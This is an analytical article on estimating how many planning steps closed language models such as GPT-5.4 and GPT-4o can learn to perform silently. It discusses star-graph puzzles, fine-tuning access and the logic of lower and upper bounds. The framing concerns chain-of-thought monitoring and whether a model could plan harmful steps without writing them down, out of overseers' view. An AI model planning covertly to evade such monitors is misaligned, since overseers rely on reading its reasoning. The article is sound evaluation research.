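# Bounding what a closed AI model could learn when evaluators cannot train it

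## Closed models, training access and what a ceiling means

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its internals private and lets others use it only through a text interface. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. An outside researcher can find out what such a model does today by sending it questions. Finding out what it could learn to do is harder, because the direct test is to train it further, and developers seldom let outsiders train their newest models. The discovery ceiling is one attempt to quantify what a model could learn. It is the hardest level of a task at which a model performs above chance after training on that level alone, with only final answers to learn from.

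Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, had different levels of access to two OpenAI models. They tested how many steps ahead a language model can learn to plan without writing the steps down, which they call latent planning, using a path-finding puzzle that gets harder one planning step at a time. OpenAI let them train the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained it on 100 solved puzzles of a single size, tested it on new ones, and repeated this for each size. GPT-4o learned to solve puzzles five steps deep but did no better than guessing on six. OpenAI offered no public training for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so they put a few solved puzzles in the prompt instead, and the model beat guessing up to seven steps.

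Xu and colleagues compare the two models in their main chart, but GPT-4o's figure of five is what it could do after training, while GPT-5.4's figure of seven is what it could do without any. They label the seven a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 would reach if somebody trained it.

### What training changes and prompting leaves alone

A language model is a very large calculation that reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and they store what the model has learned. The smallest network that Xu and colleagues trained has 1.6 million weights. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in their study whose weights anyone can download, has about 32 billion.

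Training sets a model's weights in stages. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes pretraining as the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For instance, a developer fine-tunes a model to make it a helpful assistant, and a customer might fine-tune it again to sort insurance claims.

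Customers cannot directly access a closed model's weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a procedure in which the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer. OpenAI then updates the weights on its own machines and returns the name of a new model that the customer can query. The customer chooses the examples but controls only part of the rest of the process. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI's system chose the size of the weight adjustments and the rule for making them. Training access, the ability to change a model's weights using data of one's own choosing, therefore comes in degrees, and an outsider working through an interface has a fairly limited form of it.

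Prompting does not change a model's weights. In few-shot prompting, the user places some solved examples before the real question, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide explains that the model can extrapolate from them to other prompts. (Zero-shot prompting omits the examples.) The model does not carry what it picks up this way into the next conversation. It can also read only a limited amount of text at once, and OpenAI lists being able to include more examples in a training file than in a single request as an advantage of fine-tuning. Google Cloud, which sells both prompting and fine-tuning, advises customers to start with prompting and move to fine-tuning if they need better results, but this practical advice does not establish how the two compare on a given task.

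A model can also write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The model reads its earlier steps as it produces each new one, so long reasoning can spread over many tokens. Without written steps, the model has to get from question to answer within a single run of the calculation. Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning to test this case.

Their reason was a safety method called chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning to catch harmful plans. The method works only if the model cannot do the dangerous part of its planning silently, without writing it down. A ceiling on silent planning, if real, would be good news for anyone who relies on this method.

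### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose a child watches a neighbour ride a bicycle twice round the yard, gets on, and falls off. The fall is evidence that two demonstrations are not enough, but it doesn't show that the child cannot learn to ride, since a weekend of practice might work. If the child had ridden off down the street, that would have shown that the child could learn, regardless of the teaching method.

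GPT-4o behaved much like the child. Xu and colleagues measure skill on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On five-step puzzles, with solved examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored between −0.07 and 0.24. The highest score came from puzzles with two possible answers and is equivalent to getting 62% right, when guessing would get 50%. After fine-tuning on five-step puzzles, the same model scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in four of the five versions of the task. An evaluator who could only prompt GPT-4o would have seen solid results at four steps and little or no skill at five. They could have correctly reported that GPT-4o could learn to solve puzzles of at least four steps, but would have been wrong to report four as the limit.

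Each puzzle has several branches leading away from a starting point, and the model must pick the right one. Fine-tuned GPT-4o scored −0.05 on five-step puzzles with four branches, although it did very well with two, three, five and ten. A model that can handle ten branches can probably learn to handle four. More likely, that particular training run failed, and a run with different or more examples would have succeeded. So training does not remove the asymmetry, because a failed training run is still a failure under only one method.

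A discovery ceiling applies to a model under a particular training setup, including the number of examples, the settings and the use of supervision on final answers only, and it may change if the setup does. Xu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a higher ceiling with more data, but they doubt it, partly because openly available models reached a similar limit with 2,000 to 10,000 training examples. Because a model can do better at a level it never trained on than at one it did, they also report a generalization ceiling, which is the hardest level at which a model still beats chance after training on an easier one.

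Evaluators also need to check successes, because a model can guess correctly, use a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked, or have seen the answers in its earlier training. Once they have ruled these out, a single success shows that the model has the ability, whereas no number of failures can show as directly that it doesn't.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates

A model has a true ceiling, C, on a given task when trained in a specified way. A lower bound is a number L for which there is good reason to believe C ≥ L. An upper bound is a number U for which there is good reason to believe C ≤ U. An estimate is a best guess at C and may be too high or too low.

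Either kind of bound can be true but useless. For example, every model has a ceiling of at least zero. A bound is informative when it is close to C, but a lower bound alone doesn't show how close it is. GPT-5.4's seven, taken strictly as a lower bound, is compatible with a true ceiling of seven, eight or thirty.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A lower bound can be enough to support a claim that a model is dangerous. Suppose a company relies on reading its model's written reasoning, and some harmful plan takes six steps of lookahead. A demonstration that the model can plan seven steps silently is then reason enough to add other safeguards, even if the company doesn't know the model's true ceiling.

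A claim that a model is safe because it lacks an ability needs an upper bound on that ability. Suppose the harmful plan takes ten steps. The same demonstration of seven steps then gives the company no assurance, because seven is only a lower bound and C could still be ten or more. The company would need an argument that C is below ten.

Estimates suit decisions in which overestimating is about as bad as underestimating, such as ranking models, following progress from one generation to the next, or deciding which systems deserve a more expensive test. An estimate should come with some account of its likely error, and treating it as an upper bound is risky.

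It also matters who can train the model. If no customer can fine-tune GPT-5.4, concerns about what customers might do with it are mostly about what they can elicit by prompting. But the developer can still train it, and so could anyone who stole the weights. For them, the relevant quantity is the discovery ceiling, and few-shot performance is at best indirect evidence about it.

Xu and colleagues use their figure of seven latent steps in more than one way. The caption to their main chart gives it as a lower bound. Their introduction treats it as an estimate, calling few-shot performance a "useful proxy" for the trained ceiling and reading GPT-5.4's result as a sign that scale alone does not substantially improve latent strategy discovery. This reading assumes that training would not have taken GPT-5.4 much further. They also suggest that models may have to write out complex reasoning, which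 would favour chain-of-thought monitoring, but that argument depends on seven being something close to an upper bound. They do state that their results do not rule out deeper latent planning, but a reader who remembers only that GPT-5.4 "reaches only seven latent steps" will probably take seven as a maximum.

### Who can still train a closed model

The simplest remedy would be to fine-tune GPT-5.4 and see what it learns. The company that makes a model decides whether outsiders can train it, and OpenAI is reducing that access. In 2024 it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to every developer on a paid plan, at $25 per million training tokens (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*). On 7 May 2026 it notified developers that it was restricting the fine-tuning service and would end it in stages. It has also set end dates for the models that customers could train, with the earliest listed on its *Deprecations*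 page.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | All developers on paid plans can fine-tune GPT-4o |
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer begin |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their fine-tuned versions shut down |
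| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their fine-tuned versions shut down |

The July restriction probably affects researchers more than businesses. A business that has built a product on a fine-tuned model keeps its access because it uses the model every day. A research group that trains a model for one paper and then moves on loses access after two months.

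The range of trainable models was already narrow before the wind-down. OpenAI's optimization guide lists GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for training on example answers and on preferences between answers, GPT-4o for training on images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training favours the better ones. The list includes no GPT-5 series models.

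Google offers more training access, but only through its cloud platform. The Gemini API, the simpler of its two services for developers, has had no trainable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, which directs users to Google Cloud. Google Cloud supports training on example answers, on preferences and by reinforcement. The sample code in its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* trains Gemini 3.5 Flash, a far more recent model than GPT-4o. Access may vary between customers and model versions. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports finding only Gemini 2.5 models in the tuning menu and asks for special permission to train a 3.1 model.

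An outsider could probably run something like the GPT-4o experiment on a Gemini model, because Google's supervised method trains on the answers and leaves out the model's intermediate reasoning. The method trains an adapter, an additional set of parameters that is combined with the original model. The customer chooses the adapter's size. According to Google Cloud, a larger adapter lets the model learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. A failure with a small adapter would therefore be limited evidence, because the model might succeed with a larger one.

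Anthropic offers the least training access. Its API does not currently include fine-tuning, though the company invites interested customers to ask their Anthropic contact about it. Amazon's cloud service is a partial exception. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Anthropic model, a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku. Some outside evaluators privately negotiate deeper access with developers, but researchers without such an arrangement have only the access described in public documentation.

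Time is short for the GPT-4o measurement. From 6 January 2027, no outsider will be able to train a new copy through OpenAI's service, and eight days later existing fine-tuned copies will stop answering questions there. One possible workaround is dedicated capacity, which OpenAI may in some cases sell to keep a retired model running, but this alone would not restore the ability to train it. Another is Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft lists GPT-4o among the models customers can fine-tune there, and OpenAI's schedule may not apply.

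The measurement would be worth repeating, because GPT-4o is the only closed model that Xu and colleagues trained, and they had just 100 training examples and 100 test questions for each version of the task. Anyone with enough computing power will still be able to check the Qwen results by downloading the weights and running the training again.

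## How the discovery ceiling is measured when a model can be trained

To measure a discovery ceiling, an evaluator needs a task that gets harder one level at a time and that no trick can solve. Xu and colleagues use path-finding on star graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are connected by links, called edges. A star graph has one central node with several branches running out from it, and each branch is a chain of nodes without forks. The number of branches is k, and the number of nodes on each branch, not counting the centre, is m.

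The model receives a list of the edges and the numbers of the source node, which is always the centre, and the target node, which is the far end of one branch. It must reply with only the number of the first node on the branch that leads to the target.

### Solving a small puzzle by hand

Suppose a star has three branches with three nodes each. Its nine edges might appear in this order: 2–17, 14–11, 21–9, 30–2, 25–8, 14–6, 11–25, 14–30, 6–21. The source is 14 and the target is 17. Three edges contain 14, so the answer must be 11, 6 or 30, but nothing about these nodes themselves shows which is right.

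The easiest method is to work backwards from the target. Only one edge contains 17, and it leads to 2. The other edge containing 2 leads to 30, which is next to the source, 14, so the answer is 30. A solver can also work forwards, but it must then follow three branches at once, since they all look alike until the last node. (With only two branches, it can follow one to its end and pick the other if the target isn't there.) Xu and colleagues call m the planning depth because the path from target to source is m edges long.

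A model that has learned only to name one of the source's neighbours will be right one time in k, or a third of the time here. The puzzles are designed to stop a model from doing better without tracing the path. Each puzzle has randomly numbered nodes and a shuffled list of edges, so neither a node's number nor its place in the list carries any information. All branches have the same length, and every neighbour of the source has exactly two edges, so counting doesn't help either. Training puzzles that match a test puzzle are discarded, which prevents a model from succeeding by remembering answers. Branches of two nodes are also excluded, because the answer would be the node next to the target, which a model can find with a single look-up.

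### From correct answers to a ceiling

Getting 70% right means much less when there are two branches to choose from than when there are ten. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model with 70% accuracy has a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Skill is negative when a model does worse than guessing among the source's neighbours, which can happen if it names nodes from elsewhere in the graph. A model that is always wrong scores −1 with two branches and about −0.11 with ten.

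Each depth has five versions of the puzzle, with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passes a depth if its skill on at least one version is too high to attribute to luck under a strict statistical test. Its latent planning capacity (LPC) is the greatest depth it passes. Requiring success on only one of the five versions suits a lower bound.

Evaluators first train five separate copies of the base model, each on three-step puzzles with a different number of branches, and test each copy on new puzzles of the same shape. If at least one copy passes, they repeat the process on four-step puzzles with fresh copies of the base model, adding a step each round until all five copies fail. The discovery ceiling is the largest number of steps at which at least one copy passed. Using fresh copies matters because a copy that had already learned three-step puzzles might only need to extend its method by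 one step.

The copies learn from final answers alone. The training program compares the model's reply with the correct node and adjusts the weights to make that node more likely, but gives no information about the nodes in between. A model that traces four steps of a five-step path correctly and then goes wrong gets no credit for the four, so training cannot build on partial progress. Xu and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning, which can also reward only the result, because it usually lets a model write out intermediate steps, and the planning would then no longer be latent.

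### What the trained models learned

The smallest model in the study is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It starts from random weights and is trained only on puzzles. The others are pretrained models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned. The numbers in the Qwen names give their size in billions of weights.

| Model | Training examples for each version | Discovery ceiling | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
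|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million weights) | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Each model failed one step beyond its ceiling, at every number of branches. Scores rarely fell between success and failure. Every pass had a skill of at least 0.96, and no failure scored above 0.08. Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that training on seven- and eight-step puzzles also failed, but they list scores for trained models only up to six steps.

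GPT-4o therefore got only two steps deeper than a network with 1.6 million weights. Model size helped more with the number of branches. The small transformer could not solve ten-branch puzzles even at three steps, but Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly. The total size of the graph doesn't explain the limit on depth, because GPT-4o failed on a 13-node star with two six-node branches but solved a 31-node star with ten three-node branches.

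The comparison between models is rough because they received very different amounts of training. The Qwen models went through their examples once, GPT-4o went through its 100 examples ten times, and the small transformer went through its 100,000 examples 500 times. The batch sizes Xu and colleagues list (a batch is the group of examples used for one adjustment of the weights) imply roughly 250 to 310 adjustments for each Qwen copy and about 49,000 for the small transformer. Xu and colleagues chose the sizes mainly to limit the cost of computing and of OpenAI's service.

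The small transformer first learned to name a neighbour of the source, which raised its accuracy on new puzzles to 1/k, where it stayed for a while. In the successful runs, accuracy then jumped suddenly to nearly 100%. In the others, the network memorized its training puzzles, and its accuracy on new ones stayed at the level of guessing. The Qwen models went through the same two stages, and all their failures occurred in the second.

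To see what the successful small networks had learned, Xu and colleagues looked at their attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. On graphs with four or five branches, the early layers concentrated on the target and later layers on edges progressively closer to the source. This pattern looks like the backward method from the worked example, and the failed networks did not show it.

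### An earlier report of complete failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a different type of network called Mamba on 200,000 puzzles, with up to 500 passes through the set. The models learned to get the training puzzles right but did no better than guessing on new ones.

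In their version of the puzzle, the model must give the whole path from source to target. The usual training method, teacher forcing, shows the model the correct path so far each time it predicts the next node. Once it has the first node, it can find each later one by looking up a single edge, with no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The model soon masters these easy nodes, and after that only the first node still provides a training signal. To get that node right, the model has to discover the entire backward method at once.

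They tested this explanation by changing the training. When they trained models to give the path in reverse, from target to source, the models learned it readily, because each node is then one look-up away from the node before. They also hid the correct path during training, which removed the cheat. Most models then failed to learn even the training puzzles, but some solved the easier graphs, including the first node, which models had failed to find before.

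Xu and colleagues ask for the first node only, which removes the cheat but still requires the model to learn the whole method from a single answer. Their small transformer learned the method at three steps and failed at four. Bachmann and Nagarajan used branches with four nodes beyond the centre when they measured first-node accuracy for different numbers of branches, so the two sets of results are compatible. Bachmann and Nagarajan were right that ordinary training fails on such puzzles, but their result does not show that it fails at every depth.

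### Finding a method and carrying it out

A model might fail on six-step puzzles because its network cannot carry out six steps in one run, or because training never found a way to do it. To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues tested the copy of each model that had learned the deepest and most branched puzzles, without further training, at depths from three to ten.

GPT-4o beat guessing on six-step puzzles after training on five-step puzzles, but the copies trained on six-step puzzles did not. So GPT-4o's network has weights that would let it beat guessing on six-step puzzles, and training directly on those puzzles failed to find them. The same happened with Qwen 3-32B, which trained on five-step puzzles and still beat guessing on eight-step ones. Qwen 2.5-7B was the exception, as it learned three-step puzzles but could not solve longer ones.

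Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about how many steps GPT-4o could handle. In their discussion of the results, they say it scored above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine steps, but in their abstract and main chart they give eight as the maximum for any model. Both could be right if GPT-4o's nine-step score was above chance, but not by enough to pass their statistical test. They don't explain the difference, so eight is the safer figure to quote.

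At these greater depths, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch other than the first node. The model had apparently worked back from the target and stopped too soon. Such answers earn no credit in the skill score, which can fall below zero even when a model reliably picks the right branch and so does better than guessing. The generalization ceiling may therefore understate how much latent planning these models were doing.

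Xu and colleagues then taught models the method directly, training them to write out the backward path node by node before giving the answer. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 weight adjustments and solved nearly all puzzles, including some with twenty steps. This shows that the models can read the edge list and follow it accurately for that many steps. It doesn't show that they can plan twenty steps silently, because each written node is a single look-up from the node before.

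Implicit chain of thought trains a model to carry out steps without writing them down. The model first learns to write the full path from the target back to the answer. The trainers then remove nodes from the required output one at a time, starting with the first, and continue training after each removal until only the answer remains. With two branches, the small transformer learned to solve six-step puzzles this way, although its discovery ceiling was three steps. With more branches, it still got no further than three.

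At seven steps the same network got every answer wrong, whatever the number of branches. Xu and colleagues attribute its failures on larger puzzles to the small network's limited capacity. That may be right, but a model that had only learned to name a neighbour of the source would have got half of the two-branch puzzles right, so a score of zero could equally mean that training broke down at some point.

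### What a mixture of easy and hard puzzles does

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained even smaller networks to solve puzzles at much greater depths. They used a more general puzzle, in which paths can fork and merge, and measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to choose the right first move. Their training set contained equal shares of puzzles at every lookahead up to 20. After 883 million examples, a six-layer transformer solved new puzzles almost perfectly at each of these lookaheads. When the training puzzles only went up to a lookahead of 12, the network could solve puzzles at 13 and 14 but no deeper.

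Tracing the calculation inside the trained network showed that it kept a set of reachable nodes for each node and combined these sets at each layer, rather than following one path step by step. If one set shows that node 3 is reachable from node 1, and another that node 5 is reachable from node 3, the next layer can combine them to show that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can therefore roughly double with each layer. Xu and colleagues describe the backward method as taking m steps in sequence, but a network that combines sets could cover eight steps in about three layers. This makes it unlikely that models fail at four, five or six steps because they have too few layers. When Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of 8, its ceiling stayed at three.

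Xu and colleagues think the mixture of depths made the difference. A network trained on a mixture can learn the easy puzzles first and then extend the same method one step at a time, whereas a network that sees only six-step puzzles must learn all six steps together. Their results with GPT-4o fit this explanation, since a method learned at five steps carried over to six. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used almost 9,000 times as many examples, and they let each token use information from every other token. GPT-style models let each token use information only from earlier ones, which is a handicap when the edges come in random order. A cleaner test would be to train Xu and colleagues' network on a mixture of depths and change nothing else.

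Saparov and colleagues found that even with ideal data, learning became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not solve the problem. Training the model to write out its steps made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs were still harder. This contrasts with the twenty-step success on star graphs, probably because the path back from a star's target has no dead ends, while a written search through a graph with forks can run into them.

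A developer who wanted a model to plan silently could therefore probably get past the model's discovery ceiling by training it on easy puzzles first or teaching it the method directly.

### Why the trained figure is also a lower bound

Even under the rules of the measurement, the true ceiling may be higher than the number reported. The clearest sign is the pattern of failures at the highest depth each model passed. GPT-4o oddly failed five-step puzzles with four branches. Qwen 3-32B solved the versions with four and five branches but failed those with two, three and ten. At four steps, Qwen 3-8B failed only with two branches, which should be the easiest version.

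The small transformer was just as erratic when it learned from written steps. It solved none of the ten-branch puzzles at four steps and all of them at five. More capacity could also hurt, since a version four times as wide failed on three-step puzzles with five branches, which the original had solved perfectly. As with GPT-4o, puzzle difficulty doesn't explain these results. They are probably due to luck in the individual training runs.

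If so, five failures at the next depth are weak evidence of a limit. Suppose each run on six-step puzzles had a one-in-five chance of finding the method. All five runs would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). By the usual 95% standard, five failures rule out only a success rate above about 45%. This calculation treats the five versions as equally hard, which is a simplification. Xu and colleagues do not describe repeating any version with different examples or settings. If they had tried Qwen 3-32B with only two, three and ten branches, they would have reported a ceiling of four.

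They do give reasons for thinking the limit is real. One is that models go from near-perfect scores to guessing when the puzzle gets one step deeper. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer an argument that would explain this. Suppose a puzzle has m steps, a network could learn any of c operations at each step, only one of them is right, and the final answer is useless unless every step is right. Training then gives no sign of progress until the network finds the full combination, so in the worst case it has to search through about c^m combinations. With ten candidate operations, that would mean a thousand combinations for three steps, a hundred thousand for five and a million for six.

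A fixed amount of training would then work up to some depth and fail completely at the next, which is what Xu and colleagues saw. More training would raise the limit, but in this example each further step would take ten times as much training as the last. An abrupt failure is therefore compatible with a limit that more training can raise, so the result supports their practical conclusion better than the idea of a fixed ceiling. An evaluator who expects a developer to spend a thousand times more on training than an outside researcher should allow for some additional depth.

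Xu and colleagues' other reason is that more data did not overcome the limit in the open models. But they list only one training size for each model, so the comparison is between different models. Qwen 3-8B had five times as many examples as Qwen 3-32B and still stopped a step earlier. That suggests data cannot easily make up for size, but it doesn't show what Qwen 3-32B would have learned from 10,000 examples instead of 2,000. They say that somebody should map the effect of data at different depths.

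Other results on star graphs are mixed. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether ordinary training could teach a GPT-style model the whole-path version. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained a transformer with 16 million weights on different numbers of two-branch puzzles with five-node paths, and next-token training never raised its accuracy above 50%. This is the best support for Xu and colleagues' view of data, because the network stayed the same while the data grew. However, the Clever Hans cheat was available in that test and may have held the network back.

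*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports, by contrast, that ordinary transformers reached perfect accuracy when they learned to predict the list of edges as well as the path. This small change gives the network practice with the structure of the graph but no extra information about which branch is right, and the network still needed a large amount of data to master the task. A bigger change is to train a network to predict its own next internal state along with the next token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks trained this way on 200,000 examples solved close to 100% of the puzzles on every star graph tested.

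Neither method would count towards a discovery ceiling, but both show how much the result depends on allowing only final answers. GPT-4o's discovery ceiling is at least five steps when it trains on 100 examples at OpenAI's automatic settings, and five attempts at six steps failed.

More attempts would be cheap. A five-step puzzle with four branches takes roughly 200 tokens, including instructions. At OpenAI's 2024 price for training GPT-4o, ten passes through 100 such puzzles would cost about $5. For little more than $100, an organization that still has access could rerun the one five-step attempt GPT-4o failed, using new examples, and then run the six-step puzzles twenty times instead of five.

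## The argument for few-shot performance as a lower bound

Because Xu and colleagues could only prompt GPT-5.4, they had to infer from its prompted score what training would achieve. They conclude that the model's discovery ceiling is at least seven steps, and that the strongest current models are unlikely to have overcome the limit found in weaker ones. This second conclusion requires a much stronger assumption.

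### How GPT-5.4 scored

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as a reasoning model, which can work through a problem in written steps before it answers. To prevent it from writing out these steps, Xu and colleagues set the "reasoning effort" option to "none" and told the model to return only the answer. They gave it 100 new puzzles for each combination of depth and number of branches.

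In the zero-shot test, the model received only instructions and the puzzle. In the few-shot test, it first received three solved puzzles with the same number of branches and steps as the one it had to solve. Their solutions gave only the correct first node, not the path.

| Planning steps | Average skill, zero-shot | Average skill, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
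| 6 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.09 | above chance |
| 8 | −0.02 | no better than guessing |

GPT-5.4's latent planning capacity (LPC) was therefore five without examples and seven with them. Without examples, it missed an LPC of six by one puzzle, solving 25 of 100 six-step puzzles with ten branches when the test requires 26.

With examples, the model scored well above chance on all the six-step tasks. Its weakest result was again on ten branches, where it got 42 of 100 right, compared with about 10 expected from guessing.

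Three examples raised GPT-5.4's LPC by two steps, even though they showed no intermediate nodes. They probably helped the model apply a method it had already learned, rather than teaching it how to trace a path.

### From a prompted score to a trained ceiling

Xu and colleagues give the reasoning for their lower bound in one sentence, in the caption to their main chart. They report GPT-5.4's few-shot LPC as a lower bound because fine-tuning matched or beat few-shot prompting in every other language model they evaluated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

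1. GPT-5.4 does better than guessing on seven-step puzzles when its prompt contains three solved examples.
2. It does so by latent planning, without writing out intermediate steps.
3. GPT-5.4 would do at least as well after fine-tuning on seven-step puzzles. This is the ordering premise.
4. The discovery ceiling is the greatest depth at which a model fine-tuned in this way beats guessing.

If all four are true, GPT-5.4's discovery ceiling is at least seven.

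The score is unlikely to be due to luck. A guesser has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing each version of the puzzle, and so at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing at least one of the five versions at a given depth.

### Whether the model really planned silently

The researchers switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, and this is the evidence that it did not write any out. Outsiders have to trust that the setting works, since they see only what the developer's interface returns.

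Hidden reasoning is a known worry in this kind of test. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports how well models answer questions that require chaining two or three facts without written reasoning. Redwood reached some models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers. It saw a small chance that a model sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning, which would have inflated the scores. With Google's Gemini models, Redwood always put 20 solved examples in the prompt because this made the models reason much less often.

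Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's own interface, which removes one place where reasoning could get lost. The pattern of scores also suggests that GPT-5.4 wasn't secretly writing out the path. A model doing that should have little trouble with eight steps, since the Qwen models solved twenty-step puzzles once they had learned to write out the path. But GPT-5.4 got steadily worse from five steps on and failed at eight. Occasional hidden reasoning could still raise an average slightly, and counting the reasoning tokens used for each answer would be an easy way to check.

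Redwood Research also notes that an error in the opposite direction is possible, because making a model answer immediately puts it in a situation unlike those in its training and may lower its score. An evaluator who wants a lower bound can tolerate this error, since it only makes the bound more conservative.

The prompted and fine-tuned models also answered in slightly different formats. The fine-tuned models gave the node's number immediately, while the prompted ones had to put it between two tags. GPT-5.4 therefore produced a few fixed tokens before it reached the number, and each token gave it another run of the calculation. These tokens cannot record a node on the path, so the planning remained unwritten. They may still have helped, because Redwood Research found that scores on two-fact questions rose smoothly with the number of filler tokens, which carry no information about the question.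 GPT-5.4's seven steps are therefore evidence of planning without written steps, but not strictly of planning within a single run, which is how Xu and colleagues describe it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a higher standard for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. A model that is going to write "accountant", for example, must first write "an" rather than "a". Nobody outside OpenAI can look for such representations in GPT-5.4, so the case for planning rests on the design of the puzzle, which leaves no known way to beat guessing without connecting the target to the source. Beating guessing is therefore good evidence that the model made the connection, but it doesn't show how. The number seven describes the puzzle, and GPT-5.4 may not have performed seven operations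 in a row.

### Would training do at least as well?

One version of the ordering premise is true by definition. Let C be the greatest depth that a model can reach under any procedure. Putting three examples in the prompt without changing the weights is one such procedure, and with it the model reaches a depth of seven. Because C is the maximum over all procedures, C ≥ 7, and no further experiment is needed to show this.

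However, the researchers measured the ceilings of the models they could train by changing the weights and then testing each model without examples in the prompt. This procedure excludes few-shot prompting, so a fine-tuned model could in principle do worse than the same model with examples if training doesn't make up for the help the examples gave. A training run can also go wrong, as one of GPT-4o's five-step runs apparently did.

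Examples helped GPT-5.4 a lot. Without them, it didn't pass the test on seven-step puzzles, so a training run would start close to guessing. It got 38 of 100 four-branch puzzles right at that depth, where guessing would give 25. That suggests some skill, but too little to pass such a strict test. GPT-4o started with less skill, an average of 0.01 on five-step puzzles without examples, and training still raised four of the five versions to near perfection.

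The broad definition makes the lower bound certain, but a ceiling over all procedures also includes every other way of training the model. Some of these reach much further than training on final answers at one depth. For example, Xu and colleagues' small transformer reached twice the depth on two-branch puzzles when its training began with written paths.

Changing what a network predicts during training can also help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* reports that networks trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once learned star graphs on which ordinary next-token training failed. They also did better on a variant whose paths form a branching tree and on two more realistic kinds of problem, including the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. However, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, multi-token prediction failed on at least one of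 the three sizes of star graph tested, while training a network to predict its own next internal state succeeded on all three.

On the broad definition, then, GPT-4o's five is the result of one procedure among many, so it isn't a ceiling either. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 makes sense only on the narrow definition, in which both models train on one depth with final answers alone. On that definition, the ordering premise is a prediction about an experiment that nobody outside OpenAI can run.

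Where evaluators can train a model, they could avoid the problem by also testing it untrained, with three examples in its prompt, and reporting the higher of the two scores. The few-shot score would then always be a lower bound on the reported score, and evaluators would not have to allow every other training method.

### The evidence from four models

Xu and colleagues prompted and fine-tuned four models. The last two columns below give each model's average skill at the greatest depth it passed with few-shot prompting, before and after training on puzzles of that depth.

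| Model | Zero-shot LPC | Few-shot LPC | Fine-tuned LPC | Average few-shot skill at the few-shot LPC | Average fine-tuned skill at the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

Qwen 2.5-7B was left out of the prompting tests because it kept writing out its reasoning despite instructions not to. This behaviour gives one reason to expect the ordering premise to hold. A prompted model can fail by giving the wrong kind of answer, and fine-tuning is very good at correcting that.

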